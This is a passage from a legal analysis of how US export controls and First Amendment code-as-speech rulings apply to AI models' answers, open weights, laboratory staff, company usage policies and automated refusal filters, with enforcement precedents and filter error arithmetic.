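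On 12 February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explains that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover all of it. Code with no expressive purpose or use gets no protection, so the person claiming protection must show that this particular use of it communicates something. A court should look at:

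- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- what the code is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

This departs from *Junger*, the encryption case in which the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score that only musicians can read. Krause replied that writing a score never makes a machine do anything. The opinion is closer to older cases that treated aeronautical charts as products, like compasses, even though they contain information. It also borrows a comparison from Orin Kerr, the law professor with the padlock example, who said that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make the robbery speech.

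The panel did not decide whether gun files pass the test. The complaint listed file types without saying which were CAD files and which were ready for a printer, and it claimed in general terms that all had technical, artistic and political value. The judges therefore did not rule on prior restraint or decide how strictly to review the law. They rejected the argument that the law was too vague to follow.

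Commentators disagree about who gained from the decision. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, calls it "A New Test and a New Obstacle" in a section heading. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that it improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, provided judges find the code expressive. Both can be right, because companies now have a clear way to claim protection in the Third Circuit, but they will lose if they simply say "code is speech" without describing what their code tells people.

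Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that what code can do should matter only when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. It also argues that the files "do not self-execute" and that making a gun from one takes extra software, equipment and human judgement. The petition is right that *Junger* and the new decision use conflicting methods. But *Junger* concerned a professor's teaching material, so it is less clear that the Sixth Circuit would have protected a file written for a milling machine.

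According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

The Third Circuit's test has spread. In early February 2026, California sued CTRLPew, a Florida company whose website links to guides, photographs and design files for untraceable guns. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reports that the company sued back within days, calling the material "expressive works and technical instructions". According to Blackman and Flores, a federal judge in Florida adopted the test's five factors on 27 February in a case that CTRLPew had brought, but denied the company temporary relief because it had not pleaded enough facts for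 the judge to apply them. These disputes concern state law, which applies even when no foreigner is involved.

### A gun file, an answer and a set of weights

An AI model that can produce a gun file is not itself a gun file. Suppose a user asks a hosted model for a printable receiver and the model returns machine code for it. Suppose also that another developer has posted open weights that could generate the same code. Three features that mattered in the gun cases distinguish the original gun file, the model's answer and the open weights from one another.

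| | Machine-ready gun file on a website | Model's answer containing such a file | Open weights that could produce one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work without further human judgement? | Mostly, though someone must run the machine and assemble the gun | The file does, but any explanation beside it needs a reader | No, someone must run the model and ask for the file |
| Does it have other uses? | Few, such as study or protest | Few for the file, more for the explanation | A great many |
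| Who receives it? | Anyone | One user | Anyone |
| Does section 734.7(c) apply? | Yes | Only if the model repeats a posted file | No |

The model's answer is the hardest to classify because its status depends on where the file came from. If the model repeats machine code that somebody has already posted, the developer would normally argue the information is public. Paragraph (c) removes that defence, so sending the file to a user in Brazil may need a licence. If the model writes a new file, the defence doesn't apply because nobody has published the file. It is then controlled if it contains the technology "required" to make a listed firearm.

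A user might instead upload a design file from a public website and ask the model to convert it into machine code. The design file may be uncontrolled, but the result is the kind of file that BIS singled out. Ordinary slicing software does the same job on the user's own computer, so the model adds almost nothing. Yet the company would be sending abroad a machine-ready file that may never have been published. If the conversion adds no "required" technology, the company can argue that it has sent only public information in another form, but BIS wrote paragraph (c) because the form matters.

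Sending a file to an American user in Newark is not an export. But New Jersey's law covers files sent to one person as well as files posted publicly, so a company that sends her the file for a printable receiver could face a claim under it. Checking her citizenship would not protect the company, because the state law depends on whether she has a manufacturer's licence.

The gun cases give some support to treating an explanation differently from a file. Under the Third Circuit's test, a page that teaches a user how a receiver works communicates with a person, while machine code that she sends straight to a printer mainly instructs a machine. Edith Jones's comparison with blueprints would protect more, including designs that need work before anyone can use them. Under either approach, the turbine-blade settings would be closer to speech than to machine code. The cases don't settle whose speech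 a model's answer is, because Defense Distributed was a group of people distributing files they had chosen.

Unlike a gun file, model weights can't be used by a 3D printer, and most people who download them will never ask the model about guns. This variety of uses makes it harder to justify a ban on weights as a ban on weapons, but it doesn't make the weights speech. A developer in the Third Circuit would have to explain what the file of numbers communicates and to whom, and could not rely on the answers that users might later get from it. Paradis attempts such an explanation with the comparison to an anthology, but no judge in the gun cases considered anything similar.

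The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about irreversible harm, on the other hand, applies well to model weights. If BIS forbade a developer to post a model and the developer sought a preliminary injunction, the government could argue that an injunction granted by mistake would release the weights permanently. The developer's best reply would be that equally capable foreign weights were already available. A similar argument failed in 2016 partly because Defense Distributed also wanted to post new files. That objection would not apply to a developer seeking to release only one model no better than Kimi K3.

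The same reasoning helps Commerce less with a hosted model. If a court had let foreigners use Fable 5 while it considered the June order, Anthropic could have cut off their access again when the case ended. They would have kept any answers they had received, and a laboratory might have copied some of the model's abilities, but the model itself would have stayed on Anthropic's servers.

BIS could try to write a version of paragraph (c) for open weights, so that some models stayed subject to export controls even after they were posted online. The gun rule is workable because an official can examine a file and see that it makes a receiver. To find out whether a set of weights can produce controlled technology, the official would have to run the model and prompt it, and a failure might only mean that the prompt was poorly written.

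## Who is the exporter, and what past enforcement shows

Defense Distributed chose every gun file it posted, so nobody disputed who had published the files. When a model writes new settings for a listed turbine blade and sends them to a foundry in Brazil, nobody at the company running the model has chosen or seen them. If the reply needed a licence, BIS would still have to name somebody who should have applied for it.

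### Four candidates

The developer trains the model, and the deployer runs it and gives users access. Anthropic and OpenAI do both when they offer their own chatbots. A business customer may build a product on the model, such as a design assistant for foundries. The user types the question.

The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that the exporter of a closed model's answer is the company that developed and deployed the model. It says the foreign user cannot be the exporter because the user is the recipient, like a foreign buyer to whom Boeing ships a part. It argues that the company fits the EAR's definition of an exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country, because the company decides whether to filter answers, screen users or restrict access, and can do so before anyone asks a question. The Institute calls this "the most defensible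 analysis" but does not claim that either agency has adopted it.

An American user who receives the blade settings and emails them to Munich is also an exporter.

Business customers complicate the Institute's argument. Suppose a start-up in Chicago sells the design assistant, and the developer's server in Virginia sends each reply to the start-up, which passes it to the foundry in Brazil. The first transfer is between two American companies, so it is not an export. The start-up then sends the reply abroad to a customer whose name and address it knows, so the start-up is the more natural exporter.

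The developer might still be liable, because the EAR also penalise anyone who causes or aids a violation. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the machine-tool maker Haas Automation agreed in January 2025 to a $1.5 million penalty over parts worth about $29,000 that reached restricted companies in Russia and China. BIS listed 42 violations, 41 of them for causing, aiding or abetting the shipments. A foreign user who tricks a model into an unlicensed export might violate the same provision, though BIS would struggle to collect a penalty from an anonymous user abroad.

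### Objections to treating the deployer as the exporter

A deployer could object that the user chose the question. This objection has some force if the user supplied most of the substance, as when a foundry uploads its own casting records. It is weaker for an ordinary question, because a manufacturer is responsible for what its help desk engineers tell customers, even though the customers choose the questions.

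The objection that the deployer did not know what the answer said is harder to dismiss. "Determine and control" suggests a decision to send something in particular. A telephone company can disconnect any caller, but that does not make it the exporter of what callers say. One could reply that a telephone company carries other people's words, whereas an AI company trained the system that wrote the answer. The company also decided in advance to send users nearly everything the model writes.

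Hoefer, writing in Tech Policy Press, describes the export rules as built around "discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another". Such rules assume that the sender knows what the item is.

The deployer is still the best candidate for exporter when it sends answers directly to foreign users, because otherwise there may be no exporter at all. That result would be odd, but BIS accepted it in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing.

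### Civil and criminal liability

The government can usually impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew about the violation or was careless. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this for Commerce's rules under an earlier export statute in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The Institute infers that a company would not automatically escape liability if a user had jailbroken its model.

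An export violation is a crime only if it is wilful, which generally means that the defendant knew the export was illegal. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2014), a defendant can act wilfully without knowing that the item was on a particular list.

The maximum penalties below apply to each violation. The civil amounts are those that the agencies set in January 2025.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
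| Civil | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

A reply to someone who pays $20 a month has almost no transaction value, so the fixed amounts would set the maximum penalty for each violation. If a company sent foreign users a billion replies and one in a million contained controlled technology that needed a licence, it would have committed a thousand violations. The maximum penalty under the EAR would be about $374 million. In practice, BIS chooses how many violations to charge and usually settles.

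### People who knew the rules

John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked as a consultant on an Air Force project to control the flight of military drones with plasma devices. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011) describes how he let a Chinese graduate student see weekly technical reports and gave an Iranian student access to a test device built for the project. The university's export-control officer told him the data were controlled and warned him not to take any abroad. He then went to China with a printed report, a flash drive and a laptop that held a related proposal. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, fifteen export offences and wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

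Roth argued on appeal that he could be convicted only if he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful. He also argued that he had never opened the proposal on his laptop, so he could not have known what was in it. The court upheld that conviction too, because he had discussed the controlled information with a colleague and knew the proposal relied on the same technology as the project.

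A company might therefore be unable to defend itself by showing that none of its staff read a particular answer. Suppose its testers report that a model readily explains how to make listed missile parts, and managers release it to foreign users without safeguards. A prosecutor could compare the testers' report to the warning that Roth received, but would still have to prove that the managers knew the release was illegal. Roth's jury heard that a good-faith belief that one's conduct is lawful is a defence, and such a belief is more credible when the agencies have issued no guidance on models' answers.

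Chi Mak, an engineer at a California defence contractor, gave his brother a disc with three encrypted files about naval technology, including work on making submarines quieter. Federal agents seized the disc at Los Angeles airport in 2005, before the brother could fly to Hong Kong. Mak had received extensive export training. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008), he was sentenced to 293 months in prison and fined $50,000. The sentence also covered other crimes, including lying to a federal agent.

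The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Mak* (2012) upheld Mak's convictions and rejected his free-speech challenge under the O'Brien test, which is easier for the government to meet. Mak objected that the government certified his documents as technical data only after his arrest. The court replied that the Munitions List covers categories of information, so a document can be controlled before any official has reviewed it. The same reasoning would apply to an answer a model has just written.

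The burden of proof in the case also helps AI companies. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not in the public domain. For Mak's documents, prosecutors could point out that the most relevant patent did not disclose the information. A model's answer might draw on anything in its training data, so proving that nobody had published the answer's contents would be much harder.

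Companies can commit these crimes as well. In 2007 ITT, which made night-vision equipment for American troops, pleaded guilty to wilfully exporting technical data without a licence and to leaving important facts out of its reports to the State Department. It agreed to pay $100 million. ITT had sent controlled specifications to companies in Singapore, China and Britain. Its employees sent existing documents to known suppliers, so the conduct behind the first charge has little in common with a model producing an answer nobody read. The second charge is more relevant to a company that finds such an answer afterwards and gives the government an incomplete account of it.

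Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing computer chips, pleaded guilty in 2025 even though its customer did some of the exporting itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes sales to a Chinese military university under an alias. The Commerce Department had put the university on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. The university's staff downloaded software and design technology from Cadence's online portals. Cadence could not shift responsibility by arguing that the customer had started the downloads, and an AI company would have similar trouble arguing that the customer had asked the question.

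Cadence employees knew who the customer was. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees also hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff, but the company was still criminally liable. An AI company could likewise be liable if one sales team knew that an account belonged to a missile institute. Nothing in the case suggests that the company would also be treated as knowing whatever its model had learned in training.

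### Automatic copies and honest mistakes

The closest precedent for an answer nobody read is a case involving an email server. A business owned by 3D Systems, a 3D-printing company in South Carolina, made parts from designs that customers uploaded to its website. According to BIS's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* (2023), employees forwarded some of these designs to an office in Guangzhou to get price quotes, without the customers' knowledge. The forwarded designs included controlled drawings for spacecraft and military electronics.

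From December 2014, the company also kept a copy of every employee's email on a server in Germany, so a drawing in an email went there without anyone deciding to send it. BIS still charged four of these automatic transfers as unlicensed exports, and it did not allege that the company knew they were illegal.

This precedent weakens the objection that an exporter must have chosen the specific item. 3D Systems set up a system that sent information abroad without human review, and an AI company does the same. But the drawings already existed when the server copied them, so 3D Systems could have searched its mailboxes and moved the controlled files. An AI company cannot search for replies that its model has not yet written. BIS also charged only four transfers from a server that copied email for years, which suggests that it would not try to count every answer that releases controlled technology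 either.

BIS separately charged 3D Systems with knowingly making four of the exports to China. A customer had warned the business in November 2015, and the first of the four exports took place in June 2016. A BIS agent explained the rules to the company in April 2017, but it sent another controlled file to China in February 2018. If a customer or an official told an AI company that its model was giving foreigners controlled missile data, later answers of the same kind would be much harder to defend than the first.

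3D Systems admitted the conduct and paid BIS about $2.8 million. BIS also imposed a suspended three-year export ban, which it could activate if the company broke the rules again. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the company separately settled with the State Department for $20 million and reached a civil settlement with the Justice Department for up to $4.54 million.

BIS also acted against three companies, including Quicksilver Manufacturing, that received controlled drawings from American customers for 3D printing and sent them to manufacturers in China without the customers' consent. BIS cut the companies off from American exports for 180 days, a period it can renew. An AI company that passes information from an American supplier to a foreign recipient could also be treated as the exporter, because it sends the information abroad.

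The State Department's two largest recent cases involved companies' own staff. Clifford Chance's *Sky High Penalty* (2024) describes a settlement in which Boeing neither admitted nor denied 199 alleged violations. Lowenstein Sandler (2024) reports that employees and contractors in 19 countries had received technical data without authorisation. Boeing agreed to pay $27 million and spend another $24 million on compliance. Chamber International's *Boeing to Pay $51 Million for Export Control Violations* mentions downloads by employees at Boeing's offices in China. As in the Cadence case, the company that made the files available was responsible even when someone else downloaded them.

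The aerospace company RTX agreed in August 2024 to a $200 million penalty, half of it suspended. It told investors that most of the alleged violations came from old classification errors at companies it had acquired or merged with. According to *RTX*, an account of the case in the trade newsletter WTTL, some military aircraft data reached Chinese employees because RTX's businesses had misclassified it under the EAR instead of the ITAR. Specialists at those businesses had time to study the documents, while a chatbot's filter has to classify each new answer almost instantly. If RTX could be penalized for sincere classification errors, an AI company could be too.

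### The 2026 cases

BIS continued to penalise honest mistakes in 2026. In April it announced a suspended $1.7 million penalty against a California manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that the sales went through distributors. The manufacturer had not known it needed a licence. It pays nothing if it meets the conditions of the suspension.

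Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, fared much worse. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) explains that the company and its Korean subsidiary had sent controlled equipment to a restricted Chinese customer. According to Kharon, BIS found that Applied had wrongly concluded that the rules would not cover the machines if enough further assembly was done in Korea. BIS imposed the maximum penalty the statute allowed. An AI company that relies on a doubtful legal theory, such as the claim that every answer is already published, therefore risks a large fine.

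The thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR had a problem closer to that of a model filter that misses some prohibited answers. BIS had added a Hong Kong address to the Entity List, but the company's screening software did not catch it, and eight shipments went there. JD Supra's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations* notes that Teledyne had asked its software supplier about screening for addresses alone. An employee eventually noticed the gap. The $1 million penalty also covered other violations, so it does not show how large a fine BIS would impose for an imperfect filter alone. Still, Teledyne was penalized even though it had a filter and had asked how to improve it.

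BIS considers whether a company could have caught its violations. When it penalised Bosch over shipments to Huawei, an official said the company had missed several opportunities to avoid the violations, according to Mondaq. A deployer that had tested its model, blocked the obvious dangers and investigated suspicious accounts would have a better case for leniency than one that had done none of this.

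In the main criminal case of 2026, prosecutors in March charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The case involves hardware and an alleged deliberate scheme, so it is very different from one in which a chatbot accidentally gives a foreign customer a process on the export-control list.

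### No penalty over a model's answer

No American agency has publicly penalised anyone because a model's answer contained controlled information. In the year to September 2025, BIS investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies, and BIS completed 53 administrative actions. No model's answer appears in its published tables, which omit two sealed sentencings. Most of the cases involve guns, aircraft or electronic parts. In one exception, a woman received 15 months in prison for crimes that included sending Air Force technical data to a foreign national.

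This record is weak evidence that such answers are lawful, because the government has little chance of discovering them. The 3D Systems investigation depended on a defence contractor noticing from a price quote that its parts would be made in Asia. A foundry that receives useful settings from a chatbot has no reason to report them, and no third party sees the conversation. The Institute points out that such exchanges leave very little evidence outside the company's own records.

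Companies often report violations themselves. Boeing disclosed all 199 of its alleged violations, and McGuireWoods wrote in 2014 that the Justice Department generally did not prosecute companies that made complete, voluntary disclosures. But to disclose violations in answers that nobody has read, a company would first have to search its logs for controlled information, and finding some would put it on notice. Leaving the logs unread to avoid being put on notice could count as wilful avoidance of the facts.

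A first case might therefore begin with an employee's report that managers had ignored a warning, or with a transcript that investigators find on the computer of someone they arrested for building missile parts, rather than with a routine audit. Either would give the government a specific answer to classify and a known recipient. The employee's report would also provide some evidence of what the company knew.

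### Foreign staff inside AI laboratories

An AI laboratory has less excuse for not knowing who receives a model's answer when the user is its own employee. Its engineers may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and it knows which engineers are foreign nationals. The ordinary deemed-export rule applies to those who are, even without an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

BIS has enforced that rule against employers. In 2014 Intevac, an equipment manufacturer in California, paid $115,000 to settle a case about a Russian employee's access to controlled manufacturing technology. He kept his access after the company realised it needed a licence and applied for one. In 2016 BIS stated that potential access is not a release, so it might now have to show that such an employee had actually seen the technology. If so, a foreign engineer's login to an internal model would not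 be a deemed export, but an answer from the model could be.

The State Department's case against 3D Systems also included unauthorised exports of technical data to foreign employees, according to 3D Printing Industry. Most employers can limit this risk by marking controlled files and putting them in folders that only authorised staff can open. A model makes that harder because it can write controlled information that isn't in any marked file, even when an engineer is only checking whether the model works.

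A technology control plan can handle much of this if the laboratory separates work by subject. Suppose a team wants to test whether a new model can help design missile guidance systems. The laboratory could run those tests on a separate server, admit only US persons and people with the right licences, and have a specialist review the results before anyone shares them. Foreign colleagues could continue to work on the model's general abilities. If the laboratory had trained one version on confidential defence documents, it would need to restrict access to that whole version.

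The restrictions would also have to cover conversations. Friling Law warns that debugging sessions and video calls about system design can be deemed exports if they reveal controlled information, even to someone with a lawful work visa.

Logs help a laboratory find out what happened, but they create a second risk. If a prompt produces a controlled answer, the log contains that answer, and letting a foreign engineer review it may count as a release even if the original tester was American. The laboratory could restrict logs from sensitive tests as it does the tests themselves. It should not simply delete them, because the EAR require exporters to keep records. BIS charged 3D Systems separately for failing to keep documents about its exports.

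A laboratory could also apply for licences for its foreign researchers. BIS took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in 2025. That wait is manageable for someone who will spend years on a project, but not for a hurried test before a release.

### Hiring and nationality

It is generally illegal for a laboratory to avoid deemed exports by hiring only US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. None of these people is a foreign person under the EAR or the ITAR, so export law gives no reason to reject them.

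Employers have still got this wrong. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export checks. The same year the department sued SpaceX, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them. SpaceX had cited export law as a reason. The government dropped the case in 2025 before any ruling on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

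A laboratory can reduce the risk by deciding whom to hire before asking what access the new employee may have. It should ask the same questions of everyone who will do the same controlled work, not just those with foreign names or accents.

People on temporary work visas have less protection, because the ban on citizenship discrimination does not cover them. But the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and this protects foreign workers too. The ITAR make compliance awkward because they still treat the Canadian engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship twenty years ago as Chinese. A laboratory may therefore have to keep her off a missile-guidance test that a colleague who has only ever been Canadian could join with a licence. The laboratory can defend that decision if the test involves technical data. It would have a much weaker defence if it also kept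 her away from ordinary work on the model because she was born in China.

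## What the rules imply for what models should refuse

A laboratory can keep an employee off a missile-guidance test because it knows who she is and what the test covers. The developer of a public chatbot usually doesn't know who a user is or what they will ask until a question arrives. It can set rules for users in its terms of service and train or filter the model to refuse some requests. Developers' published rules occasionally mention export law, but they mostly concern weapons and other dangers.

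### What the companies' terms say

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using the company's products to design, produce, modify or test weapons, whether conventional, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. It also forbids evading export controls when acquiring or transferring weapons. That clause would apply to someone smuggling rifles, but not to a foundry that wants settings for a civilian turbine blade. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in an archive of company terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

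Anthropic's contracts deal with export law more broadly. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit any use that breaks laws about exporting data or software. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* bar business customers from giving access to people, countries or uses that US law rules out, and require customers to cooperate if Anthropic asks to verify their identity.

Anthropic also restricts customers by location and ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars companies that are more than 50 percent owned by firms based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ownership rule is stricter than export law because a Chinese-owned company in Singapore cannot buy access even for tax advice. It is also looser in one way, because it does not affect a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris.

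OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", again including conventional weapons, but do not mention export law. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to obey export control laws, and forbid them from using the service in embargoed countries or putting anything into a prompt that "requires a government license for release or export".

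That last rule covers only what the user sends. An American engineer who pastes a listed drawing into ChatGPT may break the rule even if the drawing never leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. The rule does not apply if the model produces an equivalent drawing for a customer in Brazil, although that looks far more like an export.

OpenAI may see no gap here. In Pham's *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*, a customer posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff, who said that services have no export classification number and that providing a service is not an export under the EAR. The reply suggests that OpenAI relies on the service view, though a support email is not a legal opinion. That view does not settle whether a particular answer is controlled.

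Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the family of open models Meta released in 2025, forbids use for "materials or activities that are subject to" the ITAR, as the Llama 3 policy did. The ban appears in a list of activities that risk death or injury, next to guns and nuclear applications, so even the one policy that names a control regime groups it with physical dangers. Only general duties cover the EAR, such as the requirement in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* that users follow "trade compliance laws".

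Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI banned content that helps people obtain illegal or regulated goods, but had no separate clause on weapons or export control. The same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek prohibited military use "in any way" in the licence for its V3 model. A month later, it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software.

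### Contracts with users and the behaviour of models

These terms bind the user but not the government. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a version captured in August 2026 makes the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use complies with trade law. If BIS decided that OpenAI had exported a listed process to a foundry, OpenAI could complain that the foundry broke its contract but could not use the contract as a defence against BIS. Anthropic's commercial terms are closer to the legal position because they make each side responsible for the laws that apply to its own part, which for Anthropic means providing the service.

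Terms of service also have no direct effect on what a model writes. To control that, a developer has to train the model to decline certain requests, or run a separate filter that checks prompts and answers. In the Law Reform Institute's test, such safeguards did not stop models from giving probable technical data in response to plain questions.

A filter can also block a request that the contract allows, and Anthropic tells users that its real-time safeguards may do this. They might, for example, block a security researcher who has permission to test a company's network. Anthropic therefore lets people apply for looser safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case.

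### Dangerous answers and controlled answers

Developers usually train models to refuse based on how much harm an answer could do. Export restrictions depend on whether the information is on a control list, whether it is already public, and the reader's nationality or country of residence. Both approaches would restrict a new design for a missile's guidance system, which is dangerous and listed, but they can lead to opposite decisions on other requests.

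Suppose a US citizen in Ohio tells a model that he wants to hurt his brother and asks which garden chemicals would make someone ill without a doctor noticing. The model should refuse, even though answering would not be an export violation. The information is publicly available in toxicology textbooks, nothing leaves the country, and no foreign person learns anything.

Suppose a volunteer at an aviation museum in Brazil is restoring a retired American fighter and wants to stop a bracket from rattling. The model works out a fix that nobody has published. If the bracket fits only that fighter, the fix may be controlled, however trivial it is. Sending it to Brazil could therefore need a licence, even though it is unlikely to do any harm.

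A model trained only to avoid harm would refuse the first request and answer the second, while a model trained only on export law would do the reverse. Export law may also require a model to treat two classmates differently because of their nationalities, whereas a model that refuses on grounds of danger can treat everyone alike.

### How well software can classify technical information

To follow export law, a filter would have to classify each answer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could find the right entry on the Commerce Control List for a product. Researchers gave it example questions and a tool to look up federal regulations. The model identified an Nvidia accelerator board from a picture alone, recognised a controlled ASML chipmaking machine from its name, and combined a list entry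 with a definition from another part of the EAR.

The researchers judged the answers qualitatively and reported no accuracy rate. They also found that the model sometimes used hints in the questions. One answer cited a match between the figures in the question and the thresholds in a particular entry, which would be harder to spot in a manufacturer's data sheet full of irrelevant numbers. The institute calls the results promising but preliminary.

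It also argues that no errors are acceptable, and that having people check the model's work saves no labour because checking takes as much effort as classifying. It then sets a lower standard, that the model be at least as reliable as a human licensing officer. This standard is more useful because people make mistakes too, as RTX's specialists did when they put military aircraft data under the wrong regime.

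In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues asked a compliance officer at the University of Liverpool which of 50 publicly funded research projects should be subject to export control, based on their descriptions. They then put the same question to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, using several wordings. In the final round, they gave the models a step-by-step list of yes-or-no questions based on the university's procedure.

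| Model and instructions | Accuracy | Controlled projects it caught | Flagged projects that were really controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple question | 73.5% | 82.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step questions | 86.0% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3, simple question | 70.2% | 86.7% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3, step-by-step questions | 83.7% | 93.8% | 71.4% |

Giving the models the UK control list barely changed their accuracy. When asked to reconsider their mistakes, GPT-4o fixed 4 of its 11 and Llama fixed none. The procedure written by people who do the job helped most, but the researchers had refined it using feedback on the same projects, which probably inflated the final scores. The sample is also tiny, since the percentages in GPT-4o's best round correspond to 43 clear cases. GPT-4o caught 14 of the 16 controlled cases and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 27.

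The researchers also changed the foreign partners on one project that both models had judged uncontrolled. Adding the University of Amsterdam made no difference, but adding King Saud University in Saudi Arabia led both models to call the project controlled. Alotaibi and colleagues treat this as a bias, since the technical content was the same. That is only partly fair, because a partner's country can change whether an export needs a licence, and the question put to the models mixed that with whether the technology is on the list, which the country does not change.

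Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But both studies set an easier task than a chatbot's filter would face. A product has a data sheet and a research project has a summary, while the controlled part of an answer may be half a sentence about a process nobody has tried. The filter would also need to determine whether anyone has published that half-sentence and who will read it. Just Security concludes that current automated systems cannot reliably make this combined judgement.

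### Ten million answers a day

Even a very accurate filter would make many mistakes, because controlled answers are probably rare. Suppose a company's model gives 10 million technical answers a day, 100 of which contain controlled information, and its filter catches 95 percent of the controlled answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The filter would catch 95 controlled answers a day and wrongly flag about 100,000 others. These numbers are invented, but this filter is much better than either model in the British study.

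The filter stops 95 controlled answers and misses 5. It also stops 99,999 of the 9,999,900 uncontrolled answers, or 1 percent. Of the 100,094 refusals that day, 95 are correct, or about one in a thousand.

The result depends heavily on how often the filter flags an uncontrolled answer. The table changes only that number.

| Uncontrolled answers wrongly flagged | Wrong refusals a day | Correct refusals a day | Share of refusals that are correct |
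|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 95 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 95 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 12 |

GPT-4o made mistakes on 4 of 27 uncontrolled projects, or about 15 percent. At that rate, the company would wrongly refuse nearly 1.5 million answers a day.

The company could send flagged answers to specialists instead of refusing them, but customers would have to wait for the review. At ten minutes each, which is fast for this work, reviewing the 100,094 flagged answers would take almost 16,700 hours a day, or about 2,100 specialists working eight hours each.

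The filter would also leave the company exposed to legal liability. Five missed answers a day add up to 1,825 a year, and each one that needed a licence could be a separate violation. Some of the 95 correct refusals would be unnecessary, because the reader was an American at home or a Canadian who needed no licence.

### Five refusal policies

Just Security describes the developer's position as a trilemma: the developer cannot reliably classify every answer, cannot refuse everything that might be controlled without making the model far less useful, and risks breaking the law if it does nothing. A company can choose among several imperfect policies or combine them.

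| Policy | Main cost | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whole subjects, such as aerospace | Very high, since most questions on the subject are lawful | Strong within the subject |
| Refuse a short list of high-risk requests | Low | Good for the gravest cases, none for the rest of the lists |
| Check users' identity and nationality | Moderate to high, in privacy and lost customers | Useful only if the company can also classify answers |
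| Block certain countries | Low | Good for embargoes, weak for deemed exports |
| Answer only from public sources | High for difficult problems, low for ordinary ones | Strong under the EAR, weaker under the ITAR |

A company that refused all questions about jet engines would rarely export blade technology, but it would also turn away students, airline mechanics and most of the aerospace industry. It would still miss controlled answers on other subjects, such as a casting method that a user requests for a power station. Export controls cover so many fields, from advanced manufacturing to quantum computing, that a company that consistently refused whole subjects could offer little technical help.

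The company could instead refuse detailed help only on a short list of topics, such as missile guidance, uranium enrichment and nerve agents. Developers already try to block much of this because it is dangerous, so the policy would require little change. The model would still help with the museum's bracket and the blade settings, so some controlled answers would still reach foreign users. The policy would not be a legal defence for those answers, but the company could point to it if it asked BIS for leniency.

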